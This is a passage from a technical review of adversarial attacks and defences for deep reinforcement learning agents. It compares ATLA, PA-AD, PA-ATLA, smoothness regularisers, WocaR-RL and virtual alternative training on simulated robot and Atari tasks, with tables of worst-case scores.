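Nakanishi and colleagues trained a SAC agent and a PPO adversary in alternation. The agent became more robust than an ordinary SAC agent, but was only moderately robust compared with SAC agents trained with a smoothness regulariser. They suggest that alternation struggles to find a sharp saddle point because the agent and the adversary have to learn at carefully balanced speeds, but they didn't test this separately.

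The settings of the 2021 experiments fit this idea. Zhang and colleagues chose the adversary's learning rate, which sets the size of its updates, separately for each task. For LSTM agents without the regulariser, the learning rate of the adversary's policy was ten times the agent's in Hopper, but less than a third of the agent's in Walker2d. If the right balance differs that much between two similar tasks, a developer can easily miss it.

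The saddle point in the game of trusting and inverting is sharp because a tiny change in the agent reverses the attack. The adversary's best response is always to swap at x = 0.51 and always to tell the truth at x = 0.49. Nakanishi and colleagues instead aim for a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often but don't always choose the best one. A common rule makes the probability of each option proportional to exp(value/α), where a larger α means a weaker preference for better options.

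With α = 100 for both players, the adversary no longer reverses completely when the agent is at x = 0.8. It would receive −80 for telling the truth and −20 for swapping, so it tells the truth with probability 0.35. The agent responds with x = 0.43, and over the next two rounds x moves to 0.52 and then 0.50. The alternation now converges instead of going in circles, but only if α is large enough, which in this game means above 50.

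The softer equilibrium coincides with the max-min solution in this game because the game is symmetrical. The two generally differ, since the agent prepares for an adversary that sometimes chooses a less harmful perturbation. If α were very large, the adversary would choose its perturbations almost at random, and the agent would learn to withstand little more than noise.

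## Do agents trained this way withstand strong attacks?

Three sets of experiments, two from 2021 (whose scores are now out of date) and one from 2025, tested trained ATLA agents against new adversaries and measured how much reward the agents still earned. In all three, ATLA agents earned more under their worst attack than undefended agents did. But the margin shrank when a new kind of adversary appeared, and the 2025 results suggest that much of the benefit comes from memory and the smoothness regulariser rather than from the training adversary.

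### The first evaluation

Two training runs with the same settings can produce very different agents, so Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each method and task. They attacked all 21 with random noise, the critic attack, MAD and Robust Sarsa, and ranked them by their lowest score under any of these attacks. They then attacked the median agent with SA-RL as well and reported its results.

The most robust agents combined ATLA with a recurrent network (an LSTM) and a smoothness regulariser. Under their worst attacks, these agents scored 1772 in Hopper, 3239 in Walker2d, 3765 in Ant and 4806 in HalfCheetah. SA-PPO, the best earlier defence, uses the regulariser without the LSTM or an adversary, and it scored 1076, 2908, 2511 and 3028. In HalfCheetah, the ATLA agent scored higher under its worst attack than the SA-PPO agent did with no attack (3632).

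In Hopper, SA-PPO still fell short of ATLA when Zhang and colleagues raised the weight of its regularisation penalty to more than thirty times the value they had chosen. At the highest weight, its natural reward fell from 3705 to 1436. A policy that can barely change its output when its readings change is also slow to respond to real changes.

ATLA's lead over SA-PPO is least certain in Walker2d, where the difference of 331 points has a standard error of about 204. In the other three tasks, the difference is more than four times its standard error. However, these errors reflect variation between 50 episodes of a single agent, not variation among the 21 agents, which matters more to a developer about to train a new one. The chosen agent also might not have been in the middle if the agents had been ranked using SA-RL, which can expose weaknesses that the other attacks miss, as it did with the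 undefended recurrent agent in HalfCheetah.

### What each ingredient contributed

Zhang and colleagues also tested agents with only some of the ingredients. The next table, calculated from their results, shows how much adding one ingredient changed the worst score.

| Ingredient added | Starting point | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | ordinary PPO | +148 | +173 | +359 | −226 |
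| Adversary (ATLA) | ordinary PPO | +340 | +1,127 | +905 | +2,830 |
| Regulariser | ordinary PPO | +440 | +1,822 | +3,383 | +3,688 |
| Adversary (ATLA) | PPO with memory | +440 | +1,960 | +1,229 | +3,371 |
| Regulariser | ATLA with memory | +548 | +20 | +3,049 | +2,321 |

Memory helped little in an agent trained without an adversary. This is unsurprising, since training only on true readings gives an agent no incentive to learn to check them against earlier ones. In ATLA agents, memory raised the worst score by 248 to 1,006 points.

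The regulariser alone helped more than the adversary alone in every task. Zhang and colleagues report scores in Hopper of 976 for ATLA without memory and 1076 for SA-PPO, and in Walker2d of 2213 and 2908, yet they write that ATLA without memory outperforms SA-PPO in both tasks.

The regulariser mattered most in Ant, the task with the most readings. ATLA's worst score there was 33 without memory, 716 with memory, and 3,765 with both memory and the regulariser. In Walker2d, the two defences seem to overlap, because the regulariser added 1,822 points to ordinary PPO but only 20 to an ATLA agent with memory.

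The type of training adversary also mattered. Without memory or a regulariser, agents trained against the critic attack had lower worst scores than ATLA agents: 291 versus 976 in Hopper, 733 versus 2213 in Walker2d, −672 versus 33 in Ant, and 447 versus 2170 in HalfCheetah. In Hopper and Walker2d, training against the critic attack was worse than no defence.

No agent in the evaluation had both memory and the regulariser but trained without an adversary, so it isn't clear from the results how much the adversary added to the best agents' scores. In Ant, the undefended agent with memory had a worst score of −513, and the regulariser added 3,049 or 3,383 points to the other two agents. If it added about as much to the agent with memory, that agent's worst score would be roughly 2,500 to 2,900, so most of ATLA's 3,765 may not have required an adversary.

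### PA-AD, a different learned adversary

Later in 2021, Sun and colleagues attacked the SA-PPO agents and the best ATLA agents with PA-AD. An SA-RL adversary for Ant has to choose 111 numbers at every step, one for each reading. But a false reading affects the robot only through the victim's action, which in Ant is a list of 8 torques. PA-AD uses this to make the learning problem smaller:

1. A learned policy, the director, sees the true state s and names a target action â.
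2. A gradient solver, which doesn't learn, searches the permitted observations for the one that brings the victim's action closest to the target:

   ŝ = the observation in B(s) that minimises ‖π(ŝ) − â‖

3. The victim sees ŝ and acts. The environment moves on from s, and the director receives the negative of the victim's reward.
4. The director updates its policy by reinforcement learning.

Suppose a motor's normal torque is 0.4 and the director targets −1, but the solver can only lower it to 0.1 within the budget. The victim applies 0.1, and the director gets feedback on how much harm that did. The two-part attack that Tretschk and colleagues tried on Pong lacked this feedback.

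In principle, the smaller search can still find a worst adversary, because two false observations that lead to the same action do the same harm. Sun and colleagues prove that an exact solution of the director's problem gives such an adversary. Like the argument for SA-RL, the proof assumes a victim without memory. In practice, PA-AD also depends on how well the solver works, and unlike SA-RL it needs the victim's weights.

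PA-AD reduced the undefended PPO agents' rewards to 160 in Hopper, 804 in Walker2d, −2580 in Ant and −356 in HalfCheetah. It was stronger than SA-RL in every task except HalfCheetah. Its lead was largest in Ant, where it also reduced the number of choices the most.

### The same ATLA agents under PA-AD

PA-AD reduced the ATLA agents' scores to 1,232 in Hopper, 1,224 in Walker2d, 220 in Ant and 2,576 in HalfCheetah. The Ant agent kept only 4 per cent of its natural reward, down from 70 per cent under the worst attack of the first evaluation. The SA-PPO agents' scores fell to 856, 1,042, −1,296 and 2,512 in the same four environments. In HalfCheetah, PA-AD cut ATLA's lead over SA-PPO from 1,778 points to 64, less than a third of its standard error.

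One possible explanation is that ATLA agents learn to resist only the kind of adversary they train against. In Walker2d, the ATLA agent earned 3842 without an attack and 3663 under SA-RL, the kind of adversary it had trained against, but only 1224 under PA-AD. The SA-PPO agents are a check on this explanation because they trained without an adversary.

| Task | SA-PPO under SA-RL | SA-PPO under PA-AD | ATLA under SA-RL | ATLA under PA-AD |
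|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1076 | 856 | 1772 | 1232 |
| Walker2d | 2908 | 1042 | 3663 | 1224 |
| Ant | 2511 | −1296 | 3765 | 220 |
| HalfCheetah | 3028 | 2512 | 5058 | 2576 |

The HalfCheetah results fit this explanation well. Switching the attack from SA-RL to PA-AD lowered the SA-PPO agent's score by 516 points and the ATLA agent's by 2,482, so much of ATLA's apparent robustness was specific to its training adversary. In Ant, the switch lowered the SA-PPO agent's score slightly more than the ATLA agent's, and in Walker2d it lowered both scores a great deal. For those two tasks, the more likely explanation is that PA-AD is better at finding the weaknesses of defended agents.

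### Training against PA-AD

Sun and colleagues then trained agents in alternation with a PA-AD adversary, which they call PA-ATLA. They report that this method needs fewer training steps than ATLA. PA-ATLA's worst scores were 1529 in Hopper, 2248 in Walker2d, 2986 in Ant and 3840 in HalfCheetah, which made it the most robust of the three methods in every task.

The PA-ATLA agents scored between 1,024 and 2,766 points higher than the ATLA agents under PA-AD, and between 71 and 243 points lower under SA-RL. Training against PA-AD therefore protected the agents from SA-RL nearly as well as ATLA did, but training against SA-RL gave much less protection from PA-AD.

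Even so, testing the PA-ATLA agent in Hopper only against PA-AD, the adversary used in its training, would have overestimated its worst score by almost 1,000 points. The agent scored 2521 under PA-AD but 1529 under SA-RL, which it had not been trained against.

PA-AD also makes it possible to train against a learned adversary in Atari games, where SA-RL has to choose a value for every pixel. Against SA-RL with a budget of 0.0002 of the pixel range, a DQN agent still scored 20 at Pong, one point below the maximum. It lost every point against PA-AD with the same budget and number of training steps. In RoadRunner, the agent's score fell from 46,278 to 43,615 under SA-RL and to 0 under PA-AD. An ATLA agent would learn little from an adversary as weak as SA-RL was in these games. Sun and colleagues report that PA-ATLA made Atari agents more robust to strong attacks with budgets of up to 3/255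 of the pixel range.

### The 2025 retest

Nakanishi and colleagues retested these methods on the four robot tasks. They did not design ATLA or PA-ATLA, but they were comparing both with their own defence. They trained new agents with the original code, using eight random seeds per method, and tested the median agent over 20 episodes. Each agent faced SA-RL and PA-AD adversaries trained with PPO and with SAC, as well as random noise, MAD, a critic attack and Robust Sarsa. Every agent faced the same number of adversaries.

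The retest includes the combination missing in 2021, an LSTM agent with only a regulariser. In Ant, this agent's worst score was 3196, higher than the rough estimate above.

The next table gives the worst scores from all three tests. Each row marked "2021, with PA-AD" shows the lowest score that Sun and colleagues reported under any attack.

| Test | Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
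|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, before PA-AD | PPO, no defence | 636 | 1086 | −872 | −660 |
| | Regulariser, no memory (SA-PPO) | 1076 | 2908 | 2511 | 3028 |
| | ATLA, memory and regulariser | 1772 | 3239 | 3765 | 4806 |
| 2021, with PA-AD | PPO, no defence | 160 | 804 | −2580 | −660 |
| | Regulariser, no memory (SA-PPO) | 856 | 1042 | −1296 | 2512 |
| | ATLA, memory and regulariser | 1232 | 1224 | 220 | 2576 |
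| | PA-ATLA | 1529 | 2248 | 2986 | 3840 |
| 2025 retest | PPO, no defence | 871 | 540 | −404 | −128 |
| | Regulariser and memory | 1528 | 281 | 3196 | 2839 |
| | ATLA (no regulariser in Walker2d) | 1806 | 2359 | 2408 | 3504 |
| | PA-ATLA | 1020 | 1625 | 2700 | 3235 |

In the retest, training with an adversary as well as memory and the regulariser raised the worst score by 278 points in Hopper and 665 in HalfCheetah. Each gain is less than twice its standard error. In Ant, the agent trained with the adversary scored 788 points lower, far more than the variation between episodes can explain. So the retest gives no clear evidence that the adversary made the agent more robust in any of these three tasks.

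Walker2d is the only task in which an ATLA agent was far ahead, but that agent had no regulariser, so the comparison is between two different defences. The ranking in Walker2d also depends on the adversaries trained with SAC, which moved the agent with the regulariser and memory from first place to last. Without them, the worst scores would have been 3967 for that agent, 3284 for ATLA and 1765 for PA-ATLA.

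The score of 281 is an average over 20 episodes, with a standard deviation of 898. These figures would fit 19 early falls, each with a return of about 80, and one nearly complete walk with a return of about 4,100. If so, the attack either tripped the robot almost at once or failed, and an adversary slightly worse at causing the fall could have left the average close to 4,000. This may explain why the adversaries trained with PPO seemed to do so little harm.

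### Why the ranking changed

In 2021, PA-ATLA ranked first and the regulariser last in every task. In the retest, ATLA ranked first in three tasks, and the regulariser with memory ranked first in Ant, the only task where PA-ATLA beat ATLA. Stronger attacks explain the changed ranking in Walker2d, but several other things also changed between the two tests.

Nakanishi and colleagues think their regularised agents were more robust than earlier ones because of the LSTM. That is plausible, but they also tuned the regulariser's weight while keeping the published settings for ATLA. In Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, they trained the regularised agents for 5 million steps, whereas Zhang and colleagues had trained SA-PPO for 2 million. The longer training may matter less, because Zhang and colleagues found that training for longer did not help ordinary PPO agents under strong attacks. The extra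 tuning could make more difference, particularly if ATLA's published settings no longer gave the best results.

The retrained PA-ATLA agents must have learned less well than the originals, which probably explains their lower scores. Even without an attack, they earned 2522 instead of 3449 in Hopper, 3370 instead of 4178 in Walker2d, and 5137 instead of 6289 in HalfCheetah. Stronger adversaries can't explain this gap, because they don't affect rewards earned without an attack. Nakanishi and colleagues tuned the adversary's settings for PA-ATLA, so the method may be difficult to reproduce even with some effort.

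The attacks in the retest may also have been weaker in some tasks. In Ant, the undefended agent's worst score was −404, compared with −2580 under the original PA-AD attack. In Hopper, the best PA-AD adversary reduced the undefended agent's score to 1460, compared with 160 in 2021. Some of the difference may come from the agents themselves, because Nakanishi and colleagues used recurrent networks wherever the original code offered them. Even so, the rise in ATLA's worst score in Ant, from 220 to 2408, does not prove that the method is more robust than it first appeared.

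Chance in training may matter as much as any of these causes. Suppose the worst scores of agents trained by one method vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1,000. The standard error would then be about 400 for the median of eight such agents and about 600 for the difference between two medians. Chance could easily produce the differences of 278, 665 and 788 points between the regularised agents with and without an adversary. The true variation between runs could be smaller or larger, and the published deviations don't measure it because they are between episodes.

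### The cost when there is no attack

A defended agent may get less reward when it is not under attack. In the first evaluation, the best ATLA agents had a natural reward 14 per cent below ordinary PPO's in Walker2d, 13 per cent below in HalfCheetah and 6 per cent below in Ant, but 4 per cent above in Hopper. SA-PPO's natural reward was no lower than ordinary PPO's in Hopper or Walker2d, but it was 25 per cent lower in Ant and 49 per cent lower in HalfCheetah.

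The retest gives a more favourable picture of the regulariser:

| Training method, 2025 | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no defence | 3018 | 3895 | 5628 | 5917 |
| Regulariser and memory | 3617 | 4323 | 5543 | 5613 |
| ATLA | 3484 | 3948 | 5433 | 5082 |
| PA-ATLA | 2522 | 3370 | 5350 | 5137 |

In all four tasks, the agent with the regulariser and memory had a higher natural reward than either agent trained with an adversary. It also needed half as many environment steps. In Hopper, it outperformed the undefended agent, whose returns varied much more between episodes (a standard deviation of 879 against 71). The undefended robot probably fell in some episodes even without an attack, and a smoother policy may have prevented this.

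Whether a lower natural reward is worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a fraction p of episodes in HalfCheetah are under the worst attack found and the rest are undisturbed. ATLA's average reward is then

5082(1 − p) + 3504p

while the average for the regulariser with memory is

5613(1 − p) + 2839p

ATLA does better only if p is above about 0.44, but it outperforms the undefended agent once p is above about 0.19. These figures depend on uncertain worst scores, and a designer who cares more about preventing disasters than about average reward might choose ATLA at a much lower p.

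### Conditions of a fair test

PA-ATLA's result in Hopper shows that testers need to attack the finished agent with adversaries of a different kind from the one in its training. The Walker2d results show that they should also train these adversaries with more than one algorithm. They should use the same amount of search against every agent. It also helps to run all the attacks on an undefended agent whose weakness is already known. If they do much less harm to it than earlier attacks did, high scores for the defended agents are little evidence of robustness.

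The main result reported for an agent should be its worst score under attack, rather than its average over several attacks. Sun and colleagues compare defended agents by their average reward over five attacks, one of which is random noise. SA-PPO averages a respectable 2855 in Ant, although PA-AD reduced its reward to −1296. Using the average can also reverse a ranking. In Walker2d, SA-PPO had a higher average than ATLA (3259 against 3178) but a lower worst score (1042 against 1224). A real attacker would use the strongest attack, and adding harmless attacks to the test would raise the average without making the agent safer.

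The percentage of reward an agent keeps under attack can also mislead. In the first evaluation, SA-PPO kept 83 per cent of its natural reward in HalfCheetah and ATLA kept 78 per cent, but ATLA earned 1,778 points more under attack. A robot that moves slowly has less reward to lose, so a test should report both the natural reward and the reward under attack.

To find out what an adversary contributes to training, researchers need two groups of agents that differ only in whether they trained against one. Both groups need the same memory, regulariser and tuning effort, and enough training steps to finish learning. Each group also needs several agents, all tested with the strongest attacks, to show the variation between training runs. These tests take a lot of computation. Nakanishi and colleagues trained about 78 adversaries for each victim, so testing all eight agents instead of the median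 would have taken about 620 adversaries per method and task. Testing all 21 agents in the first evaluation would have taken between 2,100 and 4,200.

The same ε can also allow larger errors for some agents than for others, because Nakanishi and colleagues scale the perturbations with the normaliser that each agent learned during its own training. If one agent's joint speed has a standard deviation of 10 radians per second, a budget of 0.15 allows an error of 1.5 radians per second. For a more cautious agent with a standard deviation of 5, the same budget allows only 0.75. Some of the cautious agent's apparent robustness could come from facing smaller errors. Using the same fixed scales for all agents, based on the accuracy of real sensors, would remove this advantage.

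## Can an agent be made robust without training a second policy?

Training against a learned adversary takes about twice as many environment steps as ordinary training, and the developer has to tune the adversary for each task. Other defences use the agent's own network to estimate how far its actions can move within the budget, or how much return it would lose, and train the agent to reduce that estimate. In the 2025 retest, one such method had a higher worst score than ATLA in all four robot tasks with 5 to 15 per cent of the environment steps, although part of its lead came from a different base algorithm.

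### Penalising changes of action

The smoothness regulariser comes from the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, who derived it from a limit on how much value an attack can take away. For every state s,

V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ K · D

V(s) is the policy's value without an attack, and Ṽ(s) is its value under the worst adversary. D is the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the action probabilities at the true state and at any permitted observation. K equals 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest absolute reward for a single step.

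The limit is usually too loose to guarantee anything. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, K is about 19,800, while no value can exceed 100. The theorem therefore rules out a total loss only if D is below about 0.005, which is not the case if the adversary can shift an action's probability by even one percentage point. The limit is still useful for showing that training should reduce D.

D itself is hard to compute for most policies, but it is never larger than the square root of half the KL divergence, which has a simple formula for the bell-curve policies of the PPO agents. The penalty is

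½ × the sum over visited states s of max over ŝ in B(s) of M(s, ŝ)

where M is the measure of changed torques that the MAD attack maximises. SA-PPO adds this penalty, multiplied by a weight, to the ordinary PPO loss, so the agent learns to resist MAD in the states it visits without ever having to act on a false observation. States that it rarely visits have little influence on the penalty, even though the theorem depends on the worst state.

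Finding the maximum is the difficult part, and Zhang and colleagues approached it in two ways. Noisy gradient steps, as in MAD, find a bad observation but perhaps not the worst one, so they can underestimate the penalty. Convex relaxation calculates an upper bound on the maximum. Suppose a unit in the network outputs 2x₁ − x₂, or zero if that is negative. If x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, the output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Passing ranges like these from layer to layer gives a limit on how far the torques can move. Convex relaxation also encloses each unit's bent response between straight lines, which can make the final range narrower. The calculation takes only a constant factor longer than running the network, and lowering the upper bound also limits the true maximum.

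In the PPO tests, convex relaxation, the method with a guarantee, did worse than noisy gradient steps. In 2020, before learned adversaries were added to the tests, agents trained with noisy gradient steps had worst scores of 1403 in Hopper, 2468 in Walker2d and 6074 in Humanoid, a simulated human body with 376 readings. Agents trained with convex relaxation scored 1224, 2076 and 4690. This may be because a loose upper limit penalises changes of action that no permitted observation could cause. In Humanoid, the regulariser also raised the natural reward from 5271 to 6624, so smoothness can help an agent learn even without attacks.

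For a DQN agent, the penalty depends on how far the Q value of the preferred action a\* exceeds those of the other actions. At each visited state, training searches for the permitted observation at which another action's Q value comes closest to that of a\*, or exceeds it by most. The penalty falls as a\*'s lead at that observation grows, until the lead reaches a small margin c. When the search used projected gradient descent, the trained agent kept its perfect score of 21 at Pong under attack. But when Zhang and colleagues calculated bounds for this agent, they couldn't certify any of its actions as safe from every permitted perturbation.

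More smoothing eventually makes an agent worse. In the 2021 Hopper tests, a much heavier penalty cut SA-PPO's natural reward to 1436 without bringing its worst score up to ATLA's. When Nakanishi and colleagues added the regulariser to SAC in HalfCheetah, the agent's worst score rose from −51 to 2026, but its natural reward fell from 10,985 to 6350. A still heavier penalty made training unstable.

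Smoothing also doesn't train an agent to stay away from danger. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent whose route home passes close to a bomb. Even if the agent's policy is smooth, a slight deviation may be enough to make it hit the bomb.

### Estimating the worst case from reachable actions

To steer the agent away from such routes, Liang and colleagues teach it a second value function, which estimates its return under the worst attack. Their method is called WocaR-RL, for worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning. The new function satisfies

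Q_w(s, a) = the average of r + γ · min over a′ in A(s′) of Q_w(s′, a′)

where A(s′) contains every action that the adversary could trigger in s′ by showing some permitted observation. The recursion for the worst adversary in Lemma 1 takes a minimum over false observations. This one takes it over the actions they lead to, which gives the same result for a policy that always responds to an observation in the same way.

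The algorithm learns Q_w without running an adversary in the environment. A stored step already contains the state, action, reward and next state, and the environment's rules don't change when the policy does. Only A(s′) depends on the current policy, and the algorithm recalculates it from the network, so each update accounts for an attack on s′ without carrying it out.

Suppose the adversary in the ledge task can reverse the agent's decision on the ledge but not the one at the start. The ordinary value is 11 for going forward and 5 for going to the side. Q_w is −9 for going forward, because the adversary will reverse the next decision, and still 5 for going to the side. WocaR-RL trains the policy on both functions. If the agent maximises the ordinary value plus κ times Q_w, going forward is worth 11 − 9κ and going to the side is worth 5 + 5κ, so the agent avoids the ledge once κ is above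 about 0.43.

The method also includes a smoothness regulariser, with a different weight for each state:

w(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a)

The weight is 20 on the ledge, because the right action earns 10 and the wrong one earns −10. It is 0 on safe ground, where every action earns 5. Liang and colleagues found high weights in Pong when the ball was close to the agent's bat. If training makes the network so smooth on the ledge that no permitted observation triggers the wrong action, Q_w for going forward rises to 11 and the agent no longer has to take the safer route.

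Computing A(s′) exactly is too hard, so WocaR-RL uses convex relaxation to find a larger set that is certain to contain it. The minimum over a larger set can't be higher, so an exact solution with this set would give a lower bound on the worst-case value. The trained network's estimates aren't guaranteed to be lower bounds, because the network has errors of its own and, with continuous actions, the algorithm searches for the minimum by gradient descent, which can stop at too high a value. Liang and colleagues found that the estimates rose and fell with the actual reward under PA-AD during training, though on a different scale.

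The results reported for WocaR-PPO in 2022 were good but are now dated. It needed half as many training steps as ATLA in three of the robot tasks and three quarters as many in Ant. In Walker2d, its reward under the strongest attack was 20 per cent higher than PA-ATLA's. The PA-ATLA robot had learned to hop on one leg, while the WocaR robot lowered its body, which looks less like a defence against one particular adversary.

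On Atari games, they also compared WocaR with RADIAL, a 2021 method by Oikarinen and colleagues that builds an adversarial loss from bounds on the network's outputs. Like the smoothness regulariser, RADIAL makes the network less sensitive but doesn't take into account where an action leads. Under PA-AD with a budget of 3/255, RADIAL scored 13.2 at Pong, the regulariser 18.7 and WocaR 19.7. At BankHeist, the scores were 508, 489 and 754, in the same order. Training took roughly 17 hours for RADIAL, 35 for the regulariser and 18 for WocaR.

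The 2025 retest was much less favourable to WocaR-PPO in two of the four robot tasks. Its lowest score under attack in Walker2d was 3791, the highest such score of any PPO-based agent, but in HalfCheetah it was only 1566. In Ant it was −637, lower than that of an undefended PPO agent. That score came from a PA-AD adversary trained with SAC, and the agent's lowest score in Ant under any other attack was 896. Unlike the other PPO agents in the retest, the WocaR agents had no memory, and in three tasks they trained for only 2 million steps, so differences in score can't be attributed to the training objective alone.

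### Deriving the adversary from the agent's values

Nakanishi and colleagues designed a defence, virtual alternative training, that keeps ATLA's adversary without a separate learning problem. It uses Russo and Proutiere's result that an exact adversary's value is the negative of the agent's value under attack. Once the agent has learned the value of its actions under attack, the adversary's value therefore doesn't have to be learned separately.

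Nakanishi and colleagues extend this relation to a soft adversary, which prefers harmful observations without always choosing the worst. They prove that repeatedly updating the agent's and the adversary's value functions leads to the same values with opposite signs. The proof assumes a fixed agent, so it doesn't guarantee that training converges while the agent is changing.

The method builds on SAC. Leaving out SAC's bonus for random actions, one round of training works as follows:

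1. Take a stored step (s, a, r, s′).
2. Let the adversary choose a false observation ŝ′ for s′, and draw the action a′ that the agent would take on seeing it.
3. Move Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), so that the value function includes the harm from future attacks.
4. Let the adversary choose a false observation ŝ for s, and adjust the policy so that the action it takes on seeing ŝ has a higher Q value in s.
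5. Update the adversary from the new values, if it has a network of its own.
6. Run the agent for another step and store the result.

The attack in steps 2 to 5 takes place only inside the calculation. It uses the same stored experience as the agent's training, whereas ATLA has to collect a separate batch for its adversary.

The soft adversary chooses its observations with probability

ν(ŝ | s) ∝ p(ŝ | s) · exp(−V(s, ŝ)/α)

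V(s, ŝ) is the agent's value when it is in state s but acts on the observation ŝ, and p is a reference distribution, here uniform over the permitted box. The formula gives the best attack for an adversary penalized by α times the KL divergence of its attack from p. This is the softened choice rule of a quantal response equilibrium, applied to false observations.

Suppose the adversary can show the agent either the true observation, with a value of 400, or a false one, with a value of 396. At α = 4, the false observation is e^(4/4), or about 2.7, times as likely as the true one, so the adversary shows it 73 per cent of the time. At α = 1 this rises to 98 per cent, and at α = 1,000 the two observations are almost equally likely. With α = 4, the agent learns a soft value of about 397.5 for this state, between the plain average of 398 and the worst case of 396.

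The two variants of the method approximate the adversary differently. In SOFT, a neural network produces the false observations and learns from the formula above. The network is still a second policy, but it needs no value function or environment steps of its own. The algorithm resets and retrains it every 1,000 or 2,000 steps, which made learning slightly more stable.

EPS has no adversary network. With probability κ, it shows the agent the worst observation it can find in two gradient steps from a random starting point, and otherwise it shows a random permitted observation. During training, κ rises from 0 to 1, so by the end EPS always uses the worst observation it finds. A soft equilibrium therefore can't fully explain its results.

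The agent has to learn both its policy and its values under attack. When Nakanishi and colleagues removed the adversary from step 4 in Ant, the EPS agent's natural reward fell from 6251 to 3. When they adapted WocaR to SAC, it learned well at first but collapsed in all four tasks as the attack budget grew. They suggest that in both cases the policy never learned to act on the perturbed observations that determined its values. Those values kept falling, and the policy then learned from values that were far too low.

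An imagined attack can't fully replace a real one either. In HalfCheetah, SOFT agents without the regulariser had a worst score of 1290 when they collected data without attacks, 2660 when the adversary was present half the time, and 3329 when it was always present. Their natural reward fell from 9083 to 7782 and then to 6100. In Ant, even with the regulariser, an agent that collected data without attacks had a worst score of only 40. The calculation in step 2 starts from a stored state and looks one step ahead, so it gives little information about states the agent would reach only after a long series of mistakes.

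Starting with a weak adversary and gradually making it stronger seems to help. In Ant, with the adversary always present and α fixed at 4, training settled on a poor policy in three of eight runs. Lowering α gradually from 1,000 to 4 made learning stable in all eight runs, and the median agent's worst score was 3022.

### Costs and worst scores in the retest

The table gives the worst score in each task. It lists the environment steps, in millions, in the same order as the tasks.

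| Training method, 2025 | Steps (millions) | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, regulariser and memory | 5, 5, 10, 5 | 1528 | 281 | 3196 | 2839 |
| ATLA | 10, 10, 20, 10 | 1806 | 2359 | 2408 | 3504 |
| WocaR-PPO | 2, 2, 10, 2 | 1575 | 3791 | −637 | 1566 |
| SAC, no defence | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 1 | 2979 | 337 | −1953 | −51 |
| SAC, regulariser | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 1 | 2947 | 5180 | 68 | 2026 |
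| SAC alternating with a PPO adversary | 5.5, 6.5, 13, 6 | 3198 | 1343 | −354 | 1823 |
| Virtual alternation, EPS | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 1 | 3212 | 3442 | 1487 | 4647 |
| Virtual alternation, SOFT | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 1 | 2986 | 4981 | 2757 | 3584 |

The base algorithm makes a large difference. In Hopper, SAC with no defence scored 2979, more than 1,100 points above the best PPO-based agent, so comparing virtual alternation with ATLA mixes the effect of the defence with that of SAC. Nakanishi and colleagues cite earlier theory showing that SAC's preference for random actions makes an agent robust to some changes in dynamics and rewards, though the theory doesn't directly cover false observations. They also made the agent's actions more random than usual in Hopper to stop its scores oscillating, which may have added to its robustness. But in Ant, undefended SAC did far worse than undefended PPO.

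The agents trained with SAC allow a fairer test of the virtual adversary. For each variant and task, Nakanishi and colleagues trained one agent with the regulariser and one without, and reported the more robust of the two. The choice mattered a great deal. In Walker2d, the EPS agent scored 3442 without the regulariser and 323 with it, while in Ant the SOFT agent scored 74 without it and 2757 with it. The matching comparison takes the better of plain SAC and regularised SAC in each task. Measured that way, the virtual adversary changed the worst score as follows:

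| Variant | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPS | +233 | −1,738 | +1,419 | +2,621 |
| SOFT | +7 | −199 | +2,689 | +1,558 |

The gains in Ant and HalfCheetah are at least four times their standard errors and required no extra environment steps. They are better evidence for training with an adversary than the PPO results, where adding an adversary to memory and the regulariser brought no clear benefit. In Walker2d, the simpler defence was at least as good. These are still comparisons between single median agents, and the method's designers also tuned it and ran the tests.

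In the direct adaptation of ATLA to SAC, training the PPO adversary took 5 million extra environment steps, or 10 million in Ant, where the adversary used the PA-AD design. Except in Hopper, the resulting agents had lower worst scores under attack than regularised SAC. In Walker2d the agent also performed poorly without an attack, earning a reward of 3493 compared with 5866 for plain SAC.

Neither virtual variant is best in every task. EPS leads in Hopper and HalfCheetah, regularised SAC in Walker2d, and regularised PPO with memory in Ant. SOFT is more consistent, and its shortfalls of 199 points in Walker2d and 439 in Ant are within the noise of 20 episodes. Counting only environment steps understates the computation EPS needs, because it computes gradients through the value network at every update. Nakanishi and colleagues found this too slow during data collection, so EPS uses random noise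 then. For a physical robot, where each step takes time and causes wear, saving steps would often be worth the extra computation.

In HalfCheetah, both variants earned little more than half of plain SAC's natural reward, with 6027 for EPS and 5881 for SOFT against 10,985. In a mix of undisturbed episodes and episodes under the worst known attack, EPS earns more on average than plain SAC only if more than about 51 per cent are attacked. Random noise within the same budget cuts plain SAC's reward to 6411 but EPS's only to 5900, so most of plain SAC's extra speed depends on accurate readings.

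### When the best ordinary policy is also robust

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that robustness need not reduce performance, although the HalfCheetah results suggest that it does. They start from attacks that fooled DQN agents even though the best action for the perturbed observation was the same as for the true state. An optimal policy given the same observation would have acted correctly.

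They build this into a narrower model of the threat, which allows the adversary only the observations in

B\*(s) = {ŝ in B(s) : the best action is the same in ŝ as in s}

where "best" means highest in Q\*, the action-value function of the best ordinary policy. Under this restriction, they prove that some policy is best from every starting state even under attack, and that it is the best ordinary policy.

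The result follows almost directly from the definition. When the adversary shows ŝ in place of s, the best policy takes the action that is best in ŝ, which is also best in s. Its return is therefore the same as without an attack, and no policy can exceed that. In the three-state example, where no memoryless policy was best from every starting state, the adversary showed state 2 when the true state was 1. The best actions in those two states differ, so the narrower model doesn't allow the substitution, and one memoryless policy is then best from every starting state.

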